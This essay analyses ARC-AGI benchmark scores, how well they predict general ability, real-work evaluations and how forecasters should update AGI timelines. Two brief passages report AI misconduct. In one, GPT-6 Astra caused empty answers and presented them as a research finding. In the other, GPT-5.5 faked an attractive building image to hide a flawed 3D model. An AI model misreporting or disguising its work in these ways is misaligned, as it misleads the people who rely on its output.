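The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in a commercial language model, and was not pretrained on text. It starts with the puzzle, a draft answer and a set of internal numbers that it uses as scratch paper. It updates these numbers several times, then revises the draft, and repeats this cycle up to 16 times. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that it solves 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. The released o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at medium effort, though not necessarily on the same tasks. But o3 could also write an essay or fix a program, which the Tiny Recursive Model cannot do because it only turns grids into grids.

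NVARC, the 2025 competition winner, scored 24.03% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per task. NVIDIA, whose employees built it, describes it as a fine-tuned version of a 4-billion-parameter language model. The team generated large numbers of artificial puzzles to train it. NVARC also used test-time training, in which a program trains briefly on each new puzzle's example pairs until its parameters encode something close to the rule, and then applies the altered network to the test grid.

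AlexNot, the system described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, contains no neural network. Case and Danger built it to see how far they could get without one. It writes short programs that might turn each input grid into its output, and scores each by how compactly it accounts for the examples, with penalties for length and for unexplained cells. It then varies the best candidates to produce new ones, guided by pattern-matchers based on core knowledge. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, using about 30 seconds of processor time per task, which cost $0.000035. The third-placed team in 2025 scored slightly less, but on the private tasks. Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

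None of these three scores is high, so they show only that narrow programs can solve some of the tasks. The strongest counterexample is Fields Model, which is based on open-source AI and scored 91.25% on the private tasks in 2026 without internet access. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) had set a target of 85% within the contest's computing limits, and four teams passed it. A year earlier, *ARC Prize 2025* had said that the best programs mainly needed better engineering to reach that target, while matching human efficiency would need new science. The 2026 result supports the claim about engineering.

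Fields Model scored 91% without having general ability, so a high score doesn't entail it. The program may not be purely narrow, since the open-source models it uses have some breadth of their own. But those models are available to everyone, and as far as the contest's history shows, they don't come near 91% within the contest's limits without the team's work. The score was so high because the team prepared the program for one type of puzzle.

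Case and Danger say that the first ARC-AGI was meant to detect only the minimum level of reasoning about new problems, not AGI. They compare it to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used to train generations of computer vision programs. A program that couldn't read the digits was clearly bad at vision, but success didn't show that a program could drive a car.

### The designers' share of the ability

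A good reply to these counterexamples is that part of the ability that produced the scores belongs to the people who designed the programs, so we shouldn't expect to find it in the programs. Chollet's definition allows for this by counting built-in knowledge against a system.

In the 2026 contest, the team behind Fields Model also came second in the ARC-AGI-3 competition, 1.4 percentage points behind the winner. The team, not the model, had carried the skill over from still puzzles to games. Case and Danger similarly adapted AlexNot to recover differential equations from sparse, noisy measurements in physics, the life sciences and business. The same principles worked in the new field, but only after the researchers built a new version.

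Poetiq is a start-up whose software raised the ARC-AGI-2 scores of Google's and OpenAI's models. When an observer said that its approach might not transfer to real applications, Poetiq replied that the ARC solver is specialised but the larger system behind it is designed for general use, according to The Decoder. That would be a stronger claim than any ARC score supports. Testing it would mean giving the larger system several unrelated kinds of task and measuring how much human help it needed to build a solver for each.

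The same score is therefore stronger evidence of general ability when it comes from a general model that nobody tuned for the test. The abilities behind that model's score probably developed for other tasks and will probably help with them too. OpenAI says the released o3, which scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1, was such a model. If a specialised program got the same score, that would mainly be evidence of its designers' ability.

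However, "untuned" is a matter of degree, since developers have probably trained leading models on a good deal of ARC-style material. The specialised programs have also become less specialised. According to ARC Prize, the Tufa Labs entry that led the ARC-AGI-3 contest at the end of June 2026 was a small open language model that played by writing and running its own Python code. The team kept the surrounding software simple and generic, found that hand-crafted tools hurt performance, and attributed its gains to the use of images and to better underlying models. If this entry is typical, even contest scores on the games now depend heavily on abilities that developers put into general models for other reasons.

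### Whether AI scores share a common factor

General models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. A model that is good at science questions, for example, is usually good at programming too. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which compare the order of the models on one benchmark with their order on another. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

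This agreement is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 39 benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, which gives the expected score for a model at each point on the scale. Some curves are steep, so a small rise in the index takes a model from failing most questions to answering most of them. If benchmarks measured unrelated abilities, a model's index would be a poor guide to its actual scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the match between expected and actual scores is very good, and that a single dimension approximates the whole dataset well.

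The same analysis uses principal component analysis, which finds the combination of benchmarks along which models differ most, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining differences. The first combination reflects general capability, and Epoch calls the second "Claudiness" because its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is characteristic of Anthropic's Claude models. So apart from general capability, the largest difference between models has something to do with who built them.

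Factor analyses don't all agree. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors in language models' scores (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found a single general factor. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts the two studies and argues that such results depend on a wide and well-chosen range of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling that range for people, and machines may need a different one.

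The samples are also weaker than they look, partly because they mix models from different years. Models improve at nearly everything from year to year, so two benchmarks can be strongly correlated even if they measure unrelated skills. Similarly, shoe size is correlated with vocabulary among children of different ages, because older children have larger feet and know more words. Epoch AI warns that this effect will raise correlations for benchmarks with sparse data over a wide range of dates. Krakauer's analysis covers 14 benchmarks and 39 models from 2019 to 2025, and treats time as a separate dimension of the data.

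Epoch's correlations include pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would show a rank correlation of 0.7 or more by chance about 12% of the time. The median over many pairs is much more reliable than the correlation for any single pair, but the pairs share models, so they are not independent evidence.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used a larger sample of more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models, and found substantial measurement noise in aggregate scores. But many of these models are variants of the same few originals. Testing a thousand versions of one model is closer to testing one person a thousand times than to testing a thousand people. Commercial models are related too, because each company builds on its earlier work and the models all learn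 from much of the same text.

Even strong evidence of a common factor would not show what causes it. Learning mathematics might make a model better at law, or companies might train models in both because they want to sell a model that does everything. Either explanation would produce the correlations that Epoch found, but only the first would give a reason to expect a model to succeed at a job it wasn't trained for. The contest programs don't help decide between the two, since hardly anyone tests them on other benchmarks and the statistics don't include them.

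### How ARC scores fit the pattern

A loading for ARC-AGI-3 is hard to estimate because few models score in the middle of its range. Most early models scored below 2%, and the leading models of late 2026 score near the maximum when they use their own memory features. If nearly all the models in a sample score either zero or 100, there is little evidence of how closely ARC-AGI-3 follows the common factor between those extremes.

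Comparing gains on ARC-AGI-3 with gains in general capability gives a rough idea of whether success carries over. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports an Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ARC-AGI-3, without OpenAI's memory features, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. One explanation is that a small gain in general capability produces a large gain on the ARC games, so the jump in score makes the general improvement look bigger than it is. The other is that Astra improved much more at the games than it did in general, in which case the jump is weak evidence about other tasks.

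Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) compares two leading models on nine benchmarks where it judged the test conditions similar. From Astra's lead on ARC-AGI-2, it infers that Astra will cope better with uses that were rare or absent in its training. The other eight results allow a crude check of this inference from puzzles to general ability.

| Benchmark | What it covers | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
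|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Scientific research | 64.6% | 52.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Programming | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| AutomationBench | Automating tasks | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| Arena WebDev | Web development | 1797 | 1762 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Difficult questions | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| OSWorld 2 | Operating a computer | 72.6% | 72.9% |
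| AA-Briefcase | Business tasks | 1562 | 1662 |
| LiveBench | General capabilities | 82.2 | 83.4 |

Astra and Fable each lead on four of the other eight, so the ARC-AGI-2 result would have predicted the winner no better than a coin toss. Two models with such similar scores are a poor test of a correlation, and among models that differ more, a much higher ARC score surely goes with higher scores elsewhere. But people often use benchmarks to choose between the leaders, and a difference of a few points on ARC-AGI-2 seems to help very little with that choice.

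### Astra's results outside puzzles

The case for carry-over looks strongest in mathematics. Lee reports that Astra scored 170 on an index limited to mathematics benchmarks, a new record and four points above its overall score. A model that is outstanding at both unfamiliar games and hard mathematics can't be only a games specialist. But mathematics and grid games both have fixed rules, and in both the solver can check its progress as it goes. On software engineering, Astra scored 164, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

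Paid work often lacks those features. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that human evaluators compare each result with a professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best system scored 2.5% when the index launched. Eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 16.1%. Anthropic has since reported 20.8% for Astra, or roughly 50 of the 240 projects. It also reports 29.8% for Astra on RoboDojo, a test of robot control. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has no interest in making Astra look good, so both figures should be treated with some caution, but the Remote Labor Index figure is in line with other leading models' results.

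A freelance project counts only if all of it is good enough, so the gap between 99.9% and 20.8% does not mean that four fifths of the ability disappears outside games. A model that gets each of ten independent parts right 85% of the time delivers an acceptable project only about 20% of the time. An ordinary person would also fail most of these projects. Few people can produce a dimensioned floor plan and then a photorealistic picture of the bathroom, and those who can have usually spent years learning how. The index measures professional skill, whereas general ability in the sense used here is the capacity to acquire such skill. A low score is evidence against that capacity only if the system had a reasonable chance to learn.

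Epoch's tests of AI models on its own staff's work are more revealing because they show the models' mistakes. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch does regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and judged the output by the standard for employees. Astra and Fable 5.1 each met 65% of the requirements on average. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the answer-length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models under test. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as programming and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgment or picking up a style from examples.

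The last of these is a problem for the argument. ARC-AGI tests learning from examples, but Fable 5.1, which scored 90% on its second version, saw many examples of Epoch's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart. Inferring one exact rule from three pairs of grids seems to be a different skill from inferring what a good designer would leave out. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the successors of both models along with four others. None of the six met the employee standard, though two had the highest scores on Epoch's own index, so a high score on the common factor doesn't guarantee acceptable work either.

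OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed at tasks its own researchers give them. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) relays OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If researchers learned to delegate the tasks that agents are good at, the success rate would rise without any change in the models.

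The agents' success rate depended heavily on the type of work, ranging from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis. Length seems to matter less. Agents complete 35% of tasks that are twice as long, but would complete only about 21% if each were two short tasks in a row, each with a 46% chance of success. Selection may explain this too, since researchers probably delegate a full day's work only when they expect it to go well.

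In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes OpenAI's figures as evidence that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in practice. He argues that benchmarks need tasks a machine can grade as right or wrong, and such tasks tend to leave out the messiness of real work. ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case, because every game has a definite winning state. But his argument is about performance at a given date, and the real-work figures are also rising quickly. A doubling in seven months is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is improving only on benchmarks.

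### Ability, tools, context and control

A system can fail at work for reasons largely unrelated to its capacity to learn. It may lack a program the job requires, information every employee has, or a body it can control. Researchers can check this by supplying what is missing and testing the same model again. On ARC-AGI-3, this experiment showed that much of Astra's shortfall under the Standard harness occurred because it lost its earlier reasoning.

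A lack of tools explains little of the result on the Remote Labor Index. The Decoder reports that the evaluators ran the models in the same programming tools that developers use daily and added the ability to operate graphical programs. Yet the Center for AI Safety, which does the scoring, says that agents are worst at hands-on use of professional software. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building while its 3D model remained flawed. GPT-5.5 had the software but couldn't use it well enough. This doesn't show whether it could have learned to, since a freelancer who takes on a project has already had years with the program.

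Missing context may matter more in OpenAI's own research. The code that serves its models presumably follows many unwritten local conventions, and a capable new employee would also struggle with it in the first week. If so, the 25% success rate would rise with better notes and access to colleagues. Astra's error in Epoch's pilot experiment looks like a failure of judgment, not a lack of context, because Astra chose the limit itself and could see the empty answers.

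Robot control results are the hardest to interpret. A language model that steers a robot has to turn what it understands into movements, and a person who had to do that through typed commands would be clumsy too. The 29.8% on RoboDojo may therefore reflect this difficulty more than Astra's ability to work out what needs doing. Results from later models suggest that the difficulty is not permanent. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that language models now hold the top two places in its index of robot-control systems, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. It also reports that, on five benchmarks tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system gets right at least four times in five grew by eight percentage points over a year, then by 18 points, to 43%, in the next three months. Playground, which offers to evaluate developers'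 robot models, credits GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 with the acceleration. These results are some of the best evidence that success carries over to other tasks, although OpenAI and Anthropic may have trained those models for robots, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

A better test would give the model time to practise and then measure what it had learned. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes such a test, with ten household and industrial tasks for a simulated humanoid. The model practises each task five times and may keep only the notes and code it has written. It is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The test resembles ARC-AGI-3, except that the model controls a body and does recognisable jobs. If a model starts poorly but improves a great deal with practice, the poor start reflects inexperience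 with the robot, whereas a model that barely improves is failing at the kind of learning that ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to measure.

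## How far one result should move a forecast

Direct tests of AI on robots, freelance projects and research take a long time to build and run, but a benchmark score usually comes out the day a model launches. Forecasters therefore have to interpret the score before better evidence arrives. Probability theory gives a rule for how far the score should move a forecast, and a numerical example shows which doubts about the score matter most.

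### Updating by likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a high score is twice as probable if a model has become better at learning in general as it is if the model has only become better at puzzles. The ratio is then 2, and the score should double the odds in favour of general improvement. For hypotheses $A$ and $B$ and a result $E$, the rule is:

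$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}$$

A result that is equally probable under both hypotheses leaves the odds where they were, however impressive it looks.

Suppose a new model is about to be tested on hidden games like those of ARC-AGI-3. It may have become better at learning in general, which would also help it with unfamiliar jobs. It may have improved only at puzzles and games of this type. Or it may have improved little at learning of any kind, and a high score would come from exposure to similar tasks or from the test conditions. The probabilities in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

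| Hypothesis | Before the test | Chance of a high score, shared conditions | After that score | Chance of a high score, custom software | After that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad gain | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Limited gain | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Artefact | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

The updated probability of each explanation is its starting probability times the chance of the score under that explanation, divided by the sum of these products. Under shared conditions, the product is 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12, for the broad gain, 0.15 for the limited gain and 0.015 for the artefact. The sum is 0.285, so the updated probability of a broad gain is 0.12 / 0.285, or 42%.

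The 0.60 is well below 1 because even a good learner can fail for a side reason, such as losing its earlier reasoning between moves. The 0.30 reflects that specialists can also score high. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network of 75 million parameters that trained only on ARC data, so a high score on puzzles doesn't require broad ability. The 0.05 is for hidden tasks and a minimal common harness, which leave few ways for an artefact to produce a high score. Custom software makes a high score more probable under every hypothesis, but most of all under the artefact hypothesis, where the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.50. The same score therefore raises the probability of a broad gain only from 0.20 to 0.26.

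Even when systems are tested under the same conditions, a high score mostly rules out an artefact. It is much weaker evidence about whether the gain is broad or limited, and a limited gain remains more likely.

The 0.30 is also the figure most open to dispute. If the developer had built a large collection of practice games, a high score would be more probable under a limited gain, perhaps 0.50. The probability of a broad gain would then rise to 0.31 instead of 0.42. Outsiders rarely know how many such games a developer has built, so two careful people can reach forecasts eleven percentage points apart from the same score.

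The rule also covers failure. If the model does badly under shared conditions, the probability of a broad gain falls from 0.20 to 0.11. Failure on an easy test is more informative than success, so if the model does badly even with custom software, the probability falls to 0.06, a bigger change than success would have brought.

### Results that forecasters already expected

The more likely a result was, the less it can raise the probability of any hypothesis. Observing a result $E$ multiplies the probability of a hypothesis $A$ by $P(E\mid A)/P(E)$, which can't exceed $1/P(E)$ because $P(E\mid A)$ is at most 1. If a forecaster thought a result was 90% likely, observing it can raise a hypothesis's probability by at most a ninth of its previous value.

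In February 2026, traders on Manifold's play-money prediction market *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* put the chance at 46%. The main condition was an open-source program that scored at least 85% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. By December, four teams had passed that mark. For someone who had agreed with the market's estimate, this news could multiply the probability of a hypothesis by at most about 2.2 (1/0.46).

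By the autumn, forecasters were much more certain about commercial models. On 26 October 2026, those on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, expected the highest ARC-AGI-2 score before 2027 to be 96.5%, and gave a 50% chance that it would fall between 94.4% and 98.3%. They would have learned almost nothing from an announcement of 96% in November.

Forecasters should therefore compare a new result with their latest forecast, not with the score at launch. At the start of September, they already knew that Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the most similar condition. Going from about 30% to about 63% in six weeks is still a surprise. News reports could instead compare the 99.9% that Astra scored under a different condition with the 0.5% at launch in March 2026, which would make the surprise look much larger.

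### Chance, selection and related results

The o3 preview's 87.5% came from 100 tasks. If they were a random draw from all the tasks ARC Prize might have written, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.875\times0.125}{100}}\approx0.033$$

and the usual 95% margin is about twice that, or 6.5 points either way. The preview's true success rate could have been 81% or 94%. This hardly affects the update in the table, because both would be high scores. It matters more when a few points decide something, such as whether a program has passed 85% or which of two models leads.

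The formula fails near the maximum score, where it would give a run with no failures a margin of zero. It is better to calculate the probability directly. A model that fails one game in 20 would still clear all 55 semi-private games about 6% of the time, so even a perfect score can't rule out that failure rate. These margins also don't cover kinds of games that are not among the 55.

Selective reporting can weaken the evidence more than chance does. Suppose a company runs a new model on ten benchmarks. A model with a broad gain has a 60% chance of a striking jump on each, and a model without one has a 10% chance, through accidents and narrow practice. A jump on a test the company named beforehand has a likelihood ratio of 6. But if the company waits for the results and publicises whichever test went best, it will have a jump to show 65% of the time without a broad gain and almost always with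 one, so the ratio falls to about 1.5.

This objection is weaker for Astra than for most launches. OpenAI didn't design ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize published the results of all twelve runs. The six runs with OpenAI's memory features averaged 98.3% and the best scored 99.9%, so quoting the best run instead of the average added only 1.6 points. Still, the most widely quoted benchmark was the one with an enormous jump. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* gives OpenAI's figures for OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Astra scored 72.6% against 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and took 40 minutes per task instead of 75. That is solid progress, but it would not have prompted headlines about when AGI will arrive.

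Some results combine several kinds of selection. Zeng and colleagues report 95.35% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games of ARC-AGI-3. They reran the weaker games and kept the better scores, and nobody outside the team has verified the result. The custom-software column of the table fits this result better, but its probabilities may be too generous.

Several high scores at once call for similar care. Suppose a model does well on five benchmarks, each with a ratio of 2 between a broad gain and a limited one. If the results were independent, the ratios would multiply to 32, and the starting odds of 2 to 5 would become about 13 to 1 in favour of a broad gain. But a developer who trains a model on many grid puzzles may raise all five scores for the same reason. If such shared causes give the results a correlation of 0.7 whichever hypothesis is true, a standard formula for equally correlated measurements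 gives their combined worth as

$$\frac{5}{1+4\times0.7}\approx1.3$$

separate results. The combined ratio is then about 2.5, and the odds end up roughly even.

The real correlation is hard to estimate. Scores across AI benchmarks share a common factor, but part of that factor may be the broad ability the forecaster is trying to detect, and only the rest is a reason to discount the scores. Astra's two scores are the easiest case. They come from the same model playing the same games under different harnesses, so a forecaster who has updated on one should update very little on the other.

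### One score and three questions

How much one score should change a forecast depends heavily on whether the forecast is about when a test will saturate, when AI will be able to do a particular job, or when AGI will arrive.

The score is nearly all a forecaster needs to judge whether a benchmark is saturated. Astra's 99.9% left almost no doubt about ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter harness. Under the Standard harness, the best score in December 2026 was still 81.2%, according to Faisal, so a forecaster has to specify which harness the forecast covers.

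A novel-task score is indirect evidence of how well a model will do a particular job, and a trial of the job itself is usually better. A forecast of office automation should start from results like Astra's 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, as listed by Business Standard. Similarly, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that it can't, based on early evidence from a test that Epoch AI built for the purpose. A forecast of automated AI research should give such a result more weight than any puzzle score.

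Puzzle scores and usefulness can move in opposite directions. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory features. In December 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* that it was more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and he continued to use mostly Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. That is one user's judgment, though he reviews new models regularly.

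A high score should raise the probability of AGI by less than it raises the probability of a broad gain. OpenAI's Charter, as Business Standard quotes it, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Broad learning would help a system meet that definition, but the system would also need to be reliable, work for long periods without supervision, and be good at a great many things people get paid for. Suppose the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is 50% if the model has made a broad gain and 20% if it hasn't. Before the test in the table, the overall chance is 26%. A high score under shared conditions raises the probability of a broad gain by 22 points, but raises the probability of AGI by only seven, to 33%. With custom software, a high score raises the probability of a broad gain by six points and that of AGI by two, to 28%.

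### What forecasters did after o3 and Astra

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. The easier one is about when somebody will announce a "weakly general" system. According to The Decoder, such a system should handle tasks that a typical college graduate finds easy. The same system must do all the tasks, which include working from a picture to solve the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance test, and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The other question is about general AI in a more demanding sense.

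Anthony (2020) opened the easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020, and the median forecast has moved back and forth since. The table lists undated copies in order of how many people had made a forecast.

| Copy | Median, weakly general AI | Median, general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, undated, 1,523 forecasters | 21 October 2027 | 31 July 2032 |
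| Metaculus, undated, 1,531 forecasters | 30 May 2027 | – |
| Metaculus, July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – |
| Metaculus and Metaculus, August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | July 2032 |
| Anthony, 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | – |
| Metaculus, 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Metaculus, 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

When the o3 preview's scores came out on 20 December 2024, ARC Prize wrote that "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". The undated copies don't show whether forecasters took this advice, because the copies could date from before or after the announcement. The later copies show that any jump didn't last. In July 2025 the median for weakly general AI was within a month of the second undated figure, and by June 2026 it was more than a year later than that figure. The median for general AI in August 2025 was the same month as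 in the first undated copy. Another undated copy, from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), gives April 2030, so this median has moved by more than two years at least once, for reasons that can't be determined from the copies.

Some of the drift towards later dates is automatic. In July 2025, forecasters put a quarter of their probability for weakly general AI before 28 December 2025. When that date passed without an announcement they accepted, that quarter had to move to later dates. The median can therefore slip by a few months a year even if forecasters haven't changed their view of how fast AI is improving.

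Forecasts shifted much more clearly around Astra. Between 20 June and 26 October 2026, the median date for weakly general AI moved nearly ten months earlier, and the median for general AI moved 27 months earlier. The middle half of the forecasts for general AI also narrowed, from a span of about 12 years to about eight and a half.

In October, these forecasters gave general AI a 50% chance of arriving by November 2030. Their June forecast implies a chance of about 36% by the same date, based on a rough interpolation between the published quartiles. The change corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 for everything they learned in those four months. If all the news pointed the same way, Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores can account for only part of the change.

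There was plenty of other news. Claude Opus 5 had set a record in July, and Astra brought results in computer security and office work as well as games. In October, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems and Google released Gemini 4 Argon. *AI #190*, by thezvi, mentions both releases and also reports shrinking timelines to recursive self-improvement. The group of forecasters had grown too, from about 1,700 people to about 1,800 on the easier question. Comparing copies from the days just before and after 3 September would come closer to isolating Astra's effect, but it would still combine the effect of the games with that of everything else OpenAI announced at the launch.

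### Predictions and outcomes

ARC Prize's prediction that o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 was very probably right, since the preview would have had to score ten times as high as the released model to prove it wrong. It was also cautious, since even a score of 29% would have satisfied it. ARC Prize's other prediction, that a smart person would still score over 95% with no training, is harder to judge. Participants in its study solved 75% of the selected tasks they tried, but that is an average, and the prediction was about a smart person.

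The released o3's failure shows how a later result can undo an update. Suppose somebody applied the table's shared-conditions figures to the preview in December 2024 and raised their probability of a broad gain from 0.20 to 0.42. If near-zero scores on the new version had a probability of 0.3 after a broad gain and 0.9 otherwise, that person would have gone back to just under 0.20 in April 2025.

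ARC Prize was wrong in the other direction about ARC-AGI-3, where it expected people to stay ahead in action efficiency. Traders on Manifold weren't badly wrong in giving success a 46% chance, but four teams succeeded. Metaculus has erred towards optimism as well. The Decoder once reported that the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was January 2026, down from October 2042 about a year earlier. That date passed, and in June the median was two years away. So forecasters have underestimated scores on particular tests while expecting AGI too early, as one would expect if high scores are easier to reach than the abilities people associate with them.

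Before anyone had done well on ARC-AGI-3, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The headline's claim is stronger than Chollet's, and ARC Prize did not conclude that AGI had arrived when scores reached the maximum within six months.

In July 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge asked whether the very low scores on ARC-AGI-3 were an artefact that would vanish once models had better memory. That was a good guess, though using a better model turned out to matter more than improving memory.

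### The fall of three versions in turn

The first version of the test stayed difficult for AI models for about five years, the second for about 16 months before general-purpose models passed 90%, and the third for a little over five months. These shrinking intervals are evidence separate from any one score.

The same line of commercial models now scores high on all three versions of the benchmark, which makes some accidental explanations less likely. If the models had scored high on only the first version, the cause might have been a quirk of its puzzles, such as rules that were short combinations of the same few operations. But the second version removed many of those shortcuts and the third replaced the format altogether, so a skill limited to one format can't explain the scores.

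But more preparation by AI companies could also explain the speed of the fall. *ARC Prize 2025* notes that four leading AI companies reported ARC-AGI scores in their model documentation that year, which made the test an industry standard. Companies had far more reason to prepare for the second and third versions than for the first, which few people outside a small research community noticed at the time. More effort per version would shorten the time to saturation even if models' ability to learn had improved at a steady rate.

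Models that existed when each version came out all scored close to zero on it, and their developers hadn't prepared for it. These scores are only weak evidence against a broad gain in ability, because the designers of each later version were looking for tasks that people could do and current models couldn't. The low scores are partly a result of that selection.

The sequence therefore gives by far the most support to the forecast that a test of this general kind won't stay hard for long after its format is public. Someone who accepts that forecast might estimate an 80% chance of high scores on the next version within two years. By the rule about expected results, those scores could then raise the probability of a broad gain by at most a quarter of its earlier value.

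### ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize plans to release a new version every year up to the fifth, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), which summarises an interview with Mike Knoop. Faisal reports that the foundation aims to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. The new test will address what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas and not just the application of known ones. Case and Danger likewise describe it as a test of open-ended innovation, and have sketched how their program AlexNot might approach it.

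ARC Prize chose the new subject partly because of results in mathematics. According to Faisal, the organisers said leading AI systems had shown in 2026 that they could work exhaustively through open problems once somebody had formalised them, and cited reported proofs by OpenAI and by a mathematician working with Claude. On this account, people still contribute the idea that turns a vague difficulty into a definite problem.

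The most useful results will be the first ones, from models whose developers haven't seen the format. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both score close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's results table. If such a model did well on the new tasks without any changes, preparation would be a poor explanation. If we start from the 0.42 probability of a broad gain, we can assume, again only for illustration, that a good first result has a probability of 0.4 after a broad gain, 0.1 after a limited gain and 0.05 if the earlier score was an artefact. A good result would then raise the probability of a broad gain to 0.75, and a bad one would lower it to about 0.33. The bad result would change the forecast less because the designers will again have looked for tasks that current models fail, which makes a bad result likely even after a broad gain.

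High scores a year later would be much harder to interpret, for the same reasons as with the earlier versions. A large gap between a model's scores with and without its own memory features would also complicate the first results, so it would help if ARC Prize reported both scores from the start.

To test invention, the designers need a way to tell a new idea from one in an obscure paper in the model's training data, and hiding the tasks doesn't solve this. They also need a human baseline. At least two members of the public could solve each task in the second and third versions, but many people may not be able to produce a new idea on demand in a 90-minute session. If the designers compare AI with inventors instead, a low score will no longer show that AI fails at something ordinary people find easy.

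### A procedure

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes ordinary forecasts from conditional ones, which give the probability of one event if another happens. A forecaster who writes down conditional forecasts before a score appears can't adjust the likelihoods afterwards to suit the conclusion. According to the article, AI forecasters now match the best people on ordinary questions. But about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found them significantly worse on conditional ones, so it may be unwise to leave conditional forecasts to an AI.

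The article also warns that people who ask for a conditional forecast often want to know whether the condition would cause the outcome. A high ARC score may be correlated with earlier AGI because better models lead to both. Training a model to score high on ARC wouldn't necessarily bring AGI sooner.

For the first ARC-AGI-4 scores, or any similar announcement, the steps could be these.

1. **State the prior forecast.** Pick one question with a date, such as whether AI will be able to do a company's bookkeeping unaided by the end of 2028, and write down a probability. Add what the probability would be after a high score and after a low one, and say what counts as high.

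2. **Identify the test condition, the cost and the baseline.** Find out which tasks the model faced, who ran the test, what software surrounded the model, how many runs there were, what they cost and which people the score compares it with. If the announcement leaves out the software or the number of runs, use figures like those for custom software until someone supplies the details.

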